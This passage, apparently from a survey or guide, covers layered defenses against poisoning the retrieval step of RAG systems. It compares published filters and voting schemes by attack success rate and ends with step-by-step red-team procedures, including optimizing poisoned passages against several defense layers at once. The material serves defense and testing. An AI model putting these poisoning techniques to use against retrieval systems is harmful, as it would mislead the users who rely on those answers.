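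Yu and colleagues also tried three attacks designed for the auditor. The strongest plants documents that support one another. For 63.3% of questions, its claims got past both the auditor and the gate and reached the synthesizer, though they did not necessarily produce false answers. Yu and colleagues also report an ASR of 8% to 10% for this attack, which they calculated by scaling other results. They conclude that a system needs evidence from outside the retrieved text, such as provenance, once an attacker controls several sources that agree.

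When nobody was attacking, Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of questions, and 40% on HotpotQA. It answered about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with about 53% without the defense, so its main effect is that the system often declines questions it would have gotten wrong. The defense also makes the system take about 2.2 times as long. The auditor will reject a true claim found in only one document (S = 0) if the claim matters much to the answer, so it could reject the hotel policy.

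### When layers help each other

Two filters that each miss 20% of poisoned passages together miss 4% if their misses are unrelated. If they miss the same passages, the second filter catches nothing that the first didn't. Either way, the two filters remove more clean passages than one would. If each wrongly removes 5% of clean passages and these errors are unrelated, together they remove almost 10%.

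Even the 4% can be misleading, because an attacker doesn't choose passages at random. If 40 of 1,000 candidates get past both filters, the attacker only has to find one that still works as an attack. A second layer helps most when the changes that get a passage past one layer make it fail the other.

An attacker who plants several passages has trouble both getting them retrieved and evading a clustering defense, because moving the passages closer to the question also moves them closer to each other. A strict reranker might strengthen this conflict by favoring passages that all answer the question directly. An attacker who plants only one passage avoids the conflict.

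Clustering and voting also place conflicting demands on an attacker, who needs many passages that support the same answer in different ways to defeat both. CamoDocs produces such passages, but Jung and colleagues tested it against TrustRAG and RobustRAG only separately, so how well the two defenses would work together is unknown. Combining them could also make ordinary answers worse, because a clustering filter may remove the genuine passages whose agreement voting depends on.

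Voting, contradiction graphs, the attention filter and Cordon-MAS's original auditor all work only when poisoned passages are a minority of the retrieved set, so combining them doesn't help once the attacker fills most of it.

The best-measured combination adds Choudhary and colleagues' attention filter to RobustRAG's keyword vote. In all 18 comparisons, the pair had a lower attack success rate and a higher accuracy under attack than the vote alone. The two layers use different signals, so they can catch different passages, but both need several clean passages that contain the answer. The study's adaptive attack only evens out attention and has no term in its objective for winning the vote, while an attack on the pair would need to do both.

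Nie and colleagues added a defense after the chunking and reranking steps, then attacked the system with CRCP. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, the ASR was 92% without the added defense, 84% with InstructRAG, 78% with SeCon-RAG, 73% with Astute RAG and 69% with TrustRAG. CRCP targets the chunking and reranking but not the added defense, so an attack that also targeted the defense could raise these rates. However, the scoring may exaggerate them. In several tests, the ASR and the accuracy add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have counted as both correct and poisoned.

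In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) describe a two-layer system unrelated to the perplexity filter of the same name. They trained the retriever on synthetic poisoned documents so that it ranks such text lower. The model then answers the question again with each passage left out in turn, and a filter scores how much the answer's meaning and the model's uncertainty change. On Natural Questions with 5% to 30% poison, the ASR was zero in every setup with the filter. With five passages, this takes six runs of the model per question. Two planted passages with the same claim could weaken the filter, because leaving out either one would change little.

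*ShieldRAG* (2026) notes that an attacker can also mix poison from several attack methods, which makes it harder for a clustering filter to remove all of it. Its defense drafts several possible answers and searches again for evidence on each. In the OpenAI example, a search about Sam Altman could find genuine articles that the poison had pushed out of the original results. An attacker would have to plant passages for these follow-up searches too.

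### Choosing and testing the layers

The right order depends on who can write to the document store. The operator of an open-web system can't control that, so the work starts with the evidence available for each question:

1. Take a few hundred ordinary questions and count how many independent sites answer each one, since a vote depends on them. Count sites with the same owner, or with copies of the same article, as one.
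2. Index only the text that visitors can see. When Hu and colleagues hid Confundo text in a web page's code, a RAG system that had been able to answer 40 questions about the page could answer only two.
3. Use hybrid search and a reranker that discards most candidates. Test them with poison optimized for both.
4. Add a vote or an attention filter. Measure accuracy without an attack, including on questions that need several passages.
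5. Add another layer only if it catches poison that the existing ones miss and the combined false-positive rate is still acceptable.
6. Attack the whole stack at once. The attacker should minimize L_ans + Σ λ_i · L_i, with one penalty L_i for each layer, among passages that survive search and reranking. Try one planted passage and several, and remove any layer that doesn't lower the ASR.

In a closed company archive, the operator can control who writes, so source checks come before text filters:

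1. List every route by which text enters the archive, including emails, support tickets and imported web pages. Keep text from outsiders in a separate store.
2. Record the author and version of each document, and decide which department has the final say on each topic.
3. Give testers an ordinary employee's account, and then one with publishing rights. Record which false documents the system treats as official and how long staff take to trace and remove them.
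4. Assume that the attacker knows the embedding model, and use it to optimize the test documents.
5. Try any text filter on ordinary questions before turning it on. Clustering may remove successive versions of a policy, and a vote or an audit like Cordon-MAS's may reject the only document that has the answer.
6. Attack the source checks and the filters together, since a stolen account may get a document past the source checks but not past a filter that ignores who wrote it.
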